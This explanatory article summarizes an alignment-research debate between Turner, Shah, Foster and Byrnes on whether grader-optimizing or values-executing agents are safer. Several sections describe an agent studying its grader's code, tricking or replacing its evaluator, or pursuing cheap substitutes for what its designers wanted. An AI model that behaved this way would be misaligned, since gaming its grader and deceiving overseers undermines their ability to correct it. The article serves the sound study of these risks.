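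On 16 December 2022, Turner added a note to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* saying that the story doesn't aim for an AI that maximizes only diamonds, which Turner thought would be extremely hard to build. In a later comment on *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner still considered that essay a "medium-sized insight" into how agents think, one that might eventually apply to language models trained or prompted to act as agents.

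Another participant in the Soares discussion raised a difficulty for the avoidance argument. The shards that matter most after reflection may be those most closely tied to the agent's reflective thinking, such as a drive to do science or to gain power. The agent might come to treat the rest as quirks to plan around, like a person's urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it. Foster had similarly warned that a shard trained in one situation needn't be active in another. Someone else suggested training the AI while it reflects, and rewarding it when it concludes in favour of diamonds, but wondered how far an interest in diamonds learned in mazes would carry over to reflection without such training.

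Turner himself says that an AI's thinking is steered by whichever shards are active at the time. If the diamond shard is inactive when the AI decides what to think about, a power shard might steer its thinking instead. The AI would then take care not to fool itself about power, but could still be badly wrong about diamonds.

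## Shah and Byrnes: the contrast does not settle which design is safer

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought Turner's short program for a diamond-valuing agent looked much like the design Turner was warning against.

### The planning loop

In more detail, the program works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. The world model predicts the result, the diamond shard rates that prediction, and the agent stores the rating.
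2. The plan generator proposes five changes to the current plan.
3. For each change, the world model predicts what the changed plan would lead to, and the diamond shard rates the prediction.
4. If the new rating is higher than the stored one, the agent adopts the changed plan and stores its rating.
5. The agent carries out the plan, which may itself be a different kind of search, and goes back to step 2 unless it has finished.

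Step 3 of the printed code mistakenly gives the world model the old plan instead of the changed one. An agent running the code as written would keep comparing the old plan with itself and never get beyond doing nothing. The discussion was based on the version Turner seems to have meant.

Shah argued that even this version optimizes a grader's output. The world model and the diamond shard together take a plan and return a rating, which makes them a grader. The plan generator seems to exist only to find changes that this grader will rate more highly. Shah therefore asked why a high rating is not the agent's main aim.

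Shah cared about the answer because Turner used the contrast to argue against a family of research proposals. One is debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges between them. Another is iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to reach better judgements than they could alone, then train new assistants on those judgements. Shah wanted a definition of "grader-optimizer" that covered the agents such methods might produce, left out Turner's program, and implied a high risk of disaster for those agents but not for values-executors. Unless the definition did all three, Turner's argument would be no reason to drop debate or amplification in favour of shard theory.

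Turner replied with an analogy to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes the small change to the network that most quickly reduces the loss, a measure of error. This is very different from picking at random among the networks with the lowest possible loss. Shah thought the random pick was still a decent first approximation to gradient descent, though one could construct exceptions, such as a best solution closely surrounded by very high losses. Turner answered with an experiment on DeepMind's Gopher language models, which Quintin Pope had pointed out. It compared training a model with 1.4 billion parameters directly with training it to imitate one with 7.1 billion. Imitation reduced the training loss, which Turner argued could not happen if direct training already found the lowest loss the smaller model could reach. Shah did not really disagree,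 but did not see why it mattered.

The exception Shah mentioned also applies to plans. An agent that improves its plan step by step probably won't reach a blind spot if all the neighbouring plans look bad. But it can reach one if each step raises the plan's rating, as when a series of small savings turns a diamond factory into a factory for something cheaper.

### A shard for the grader's output

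Shah also asked what change would turn the program into a grader-optimizer. Turner first suggested replacing the diamond shard with a "diamond-shard shard", which supports plans to the extent that they will make the diamond grader give high ratings.

Shah wrote out the two versions. The first rates a plan by how many diamonds the world model predicts it will lead to, and the second by what the world model predicts the diamond grader will output. Everything else in the planner stays the same, so the second agent does not search any harder for mistakes. It also isn't obviously bad at making diamonds, since it might do well if the grader examines plans carefully and gives low ratings to those that would trick or replace it. The danger would then depend on how often the grader fails to detect a trick.

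Turner corrected the first answer by saying that the plan generator would have to change too, because the rewards that create a shard also train the generator. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different ideas, as well as rating the same ideas differently, because they have spent years caring about different things and learning from different experiences. An agent rewarded for raising the diamond grader's output will have learned tricks for doing so and will readily propose studying the grader's code, while an agent rewarded for diamonds will mostly have ideas about diamonds. The second agent could still come across a plan that its shard overrates, but Turner would be surprised if it proposed attacking its own judgement, since nothing in its past rewarded that.

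Experiments support part of this. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) examines MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games using a model it has learned. The model was poor at evaluating ways of playing that it had not encountered in training, which limited how much planning could improve MuZero's play. But MuZero's search favours moves suggested by its trained generator, and this steered it towards moves that the model could evaluate more accurately. A trained generator can therefore keep a search away from an evaluator's errors by keeping the search close to familiar behaviour. This protection should be weakest for the new kinds of plan that hard problems require.

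Training can also lead a generator towards errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also used reinforcement learning to train the answering model to earn high ratings from the small reward model. As in their best-of-n experiments, the large model's rating of the answers rose and then fell. Turner's account predicts this for a generator rewarded for a grader's output. But the people or programs that reward an agent for diamonds can make mistakes too, and an agent trained on those mistakes would learn to repeat them.

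This was close to Shah's rejoinder. He accepted that different rewards produce different generators but could not see how this changed the conclusion. If an agent's safety depends on the rewards it received, anyone arguing that one design is safer has to explain how those rewards come about. Turner's contrast compares finished agents and leaves out their training. Shah's example was "almost-value-child", whose mother meant him to value working hard and behaving well. He instead values challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner would need to explain what in the child's upbringing would have prevented this.

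Turner had offered part of an answer in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. In that proposal, the developers replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the agent for approaching them, so that it doesn't just learn to go to shiny things or gems. They do this early, before the agent can link its thoughts over time or knows that it is in training, so it can't yet behave well just to protect some other value. This should rule out substitutes that the developers think of and can recognise, but it gives less protection against one that also fools them.

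### Can an agent be wrong by its own standards?

Charles Foster defended a version of Turner's view. He thought that grader-optimization is self-defeating and that even an agent with bad goals would abandon it on reflection. Shah replied that this depends on whether the agent can reflect on its own evaluator.

If an agent has no standard other than its grader, nothing inside the agent could count as the grader being mistaken. Shah's example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the actions it expects to bring the most external reward. AIXI would not serve its own interests better by ignoring that reward. People might say the reward is wrong, but they would be judging it by their own standard, not AIXI's. Foster agreed that he had claimed too much about agents of this kind.

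Shah argued that an agent that can reflect will try to avoid errors whichever design it has, and that values-executors will have to work at it too. For example, an AI that values diamonds might find a way to save energy in its factories that leaves impurities in the stones, and be unsure whether an impure stone is still a diamond. It runs so many factories that a saving of 0.001% matters, so it spends time working out what it means by "diamond". One could say that its search for efficiency is testing the weak points of its concept of a diamond, and that it has to defend the concept against that search.

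Foster answered that in this agent both the search and the defence serve the aim of making diamonds. The AI might look for savings that raise no doubts about purity. It might also accept 99.9% purity only after committing never to lower the threshold again. Foster guessed, with low confidence, that the AI would end up tolerating about as much impurity as it did when it first formed the concept.

Foster also found a case that Shah's symmetry doesn't cover. Suppose a grader has two parts, one that predicts the outcome of a plan and one that scores the predicted outcome. An agent that wants a high score for the *actual* outcome has a reason to correct bad predictions, while an agent that wants a high rating for the *plan* has a reason to exploit them. So the two designs differ in how they treat mistakes about what will happen, which can be checked against what does happen. Shah's argument is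 much stronger for mistakes about what should count as a diamond, because the AI with the impure stones has only its own concept to check against.

### Fooled shards and wrong shards

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued that the AI can misunderstand what the programmer wants in either design. The programmer wants diamonds as the programmer understands them. In Turner's preferred design, the values-executor, the AI pursues diamonds as the AI understands them. In the design Turner rejects, it pursues diamonds as the grader understands them. Either AI may find something that fits the understanding it pursues but not the programmer's. The programmer will think the AI has exploited a loophole, while a values-executor will think it has found a clever way to make lots of diamonds. Byrnes said the conflict is still there in Turner's design, "just off-stage", and seems absent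 only because one can temporarily forget that the programmer exists.

A commenter's example shows why reflection doesn't remove this conflict. An AI is choosing whether to simulate other superintelligences, research diamonds or research liemonds, which are cheap fake diamonds. It knows that a hostile superintelligence might manipulate it, so it rules out the simulations, as Turner predicts. It then chooses liemonds over diamonds because it can make far more of them, which is not a mistake by its own values.

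A shard is fooled when the agent expects a plan to produce what the shard favours and the plan produces something else, as in Foster's example of an adversary who tricks a diamond-making AI into producing cubic zirconia. A shard is wrong when the plan produces what the shard favours, but the designers wanted something else. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine explaining the whole plan to the agent beforehand. An agent with a fooled shard would change its mind, while an agent with a wrong shard, such as one that values liemonds, would carry on. Turner's argument about reflection gives agents a reason to guard only against being fooled.

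Turner also argued that shards need not be perfect because some flaws matter little. A shard that took over all of someone's decisions whenever they saw a particular QR code, and was otherwise inactive, would probably make little difference to their life. Shah agreed that losing or adding a small rule might be harmless, but worried about shards that aim at the wrong thing. Developers might reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistake them for real ones, or for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when the rocks happen to be diamonds. The AI might then fill the universe with pictures or clear quartz. Turner stresses that shards do the optimizing and are not optimized against, but Shah thought this made a wrong shard dangerous, since the AI would use all its abilities to pursue that shard's goal.

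Byrnes also thought that much of Turner's case applied only to simple graders that never change, score an enormous range of plans and can't consider whether a plan seems "sketchy". A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and average their grades. It would probably work just as well if a few patterns were missing, so shards aren't the only evaluators that can tolerate small flaws.

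Turner and Byrnes later talked, and Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to unclear writing. In December 2022, Turner clarified that merely using a grader doesn't make an agent a grader-optimizer. This answers the complaint that Turner was rejecting all graders, but it still leaves out the programmer.

### One requirement or two?

Foster then argued that values-execution was still more promising, starting with what an agent's decisions depend on. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to test AI, an agent might learn to go to the coin or to the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the agent behaves the same way in either case, and researchers can tell which goal it learned only by moving the coin. Foster therefore thought that alignment mainly means getting an agent to make the right decisions for the right reasons.

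On this view, a values-executor only needs its decisions to depend on whether a plan will produce diamonds. A grader-optimizer needs its decisions to depend on the grader's evaluation, and it also needs a grader that it can't exploit. Foster expected that teaching one agent the concept of diamonds would be about as hard as teaching the other the concept of its grader. Even if "diamond" was harder to teach, he thought the difference would be tiny compared with the difficulty of building a grader that nothing could exploit. Once a values-executor really aimed at diamonds, its developers could also leave it to improve its own judgement.

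Shah called this a good heuristic but not a decisive argument, because both requirements might come from the same underlying problem, that of judging an AI's plans accurately. The argument goes like this:

1. To give an AI the right values, developers must reward the right plans and thoughts.
2. If they can't judge its plans accurately, they will sometimes reward the wrong ones, and so probably instil the wrong values.
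3. Instilling the right values therefore requires accurate judgement of plans.
4. Accurate judgement of plans is also what a robust grader needs.
5. So developers who can meet Foster's single requirement can probably meet the other one as well.

Shah admitted that this was loose. Perhaps judging plans 80% as well as one would like is enough to instil good values, while a grader-optimizer needs more than 99%. That gap could be very important. A values-executor's developers need good judgement during training, whereas a grader has to withstand every plan the agent ever thinks of, even after it becomes much smarter.

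In a comment written after a conversation with Turner, Shah argued that it isn't obviously safe to let a values-executor become smarter either. If people could edit their own brains, several would probably destroy themselves through carelessness. A careful values-executor would think ahead about such changes, but a good grader would also reject a plan to make the agent much more powerful without improving the grader to match. Shah also proposed letting the grader see all the reasoning behind a plan, so that it could check what a DNA sequence was for before approving its release into a pond. These safeguards make a grader harder to fool, but they depend on its judgement keeping up with the agent, which Turner doubts.

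Shah's plan was to use a robust grader to oversee training and accept whatever motivations resulted, not to set out to build a grader-optimizer. Foster's own example of an AI learning to do a backflip fits this approach. People judge the AI's attempts, and it can come to aim at doing a backflip rather than at their approval, without anyone having to define a backflip precisely.

Foster thought the deeper problem was understanding, in terms people can follow, why an AI makes its decisions. Developers who could do this might see which motives they were reinforcing, even when the AI's plans were too complex to check. Shah accepted this as a way of judging plans accurately, and asked whether Foster now agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was more promising.

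Foster agreed it wasn't obvious, but still favoured values-execution. Even with such tools, a grader-optimizer would only want high ratings, and people would have to keep checking that it wasn't deceiving them. Foster preferred an agent that wanted the right thing in the first place. Shah replied that people don't yet know exactly what they want an AI to want. They might prefer it to do some scientific research and nothing else, or to help them work out their values. For such tasks Shah would choose a grader-optimizer if those were the only two options, though a third design seemed more likely. Shah felt that the two of them had "basically converged".

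### Turner's summary of the disagreement

Turner tried to summarize his separate argument with Shah by guessing how difficult each of them found the two designs. With either design, the first step is to give an agent the intended kind of motivation, and the second is to make sure that an agent with this motivation does good things.

| Step | Design | Turner's view | Shah's view, as Turner guessed it |
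|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended motivation | Grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| | Values-executor | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results from that motivation | Grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| | Values-executor | Hard | Hard |

Turner thought they now agreed on which agents were which, and that their main remaining disagreement was about the first step. Shah did not address the individual ratings, but rejected the agreement they were based on. Turner's argument had two parts: grader-optimizers are dangerous, and methods such as debate produce grader-optimizers. Shah could not say which part was wrong, because Turner's explanations had not made clear enough what a grader-optimizer was. The clearest definition Shah could think of was an agent whose grader itself approves of plans to trick it. Under that definition, Turner's program would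 not be a grader-optimizer, but whether an agent built to seek human approval was one would depend on how it worked.
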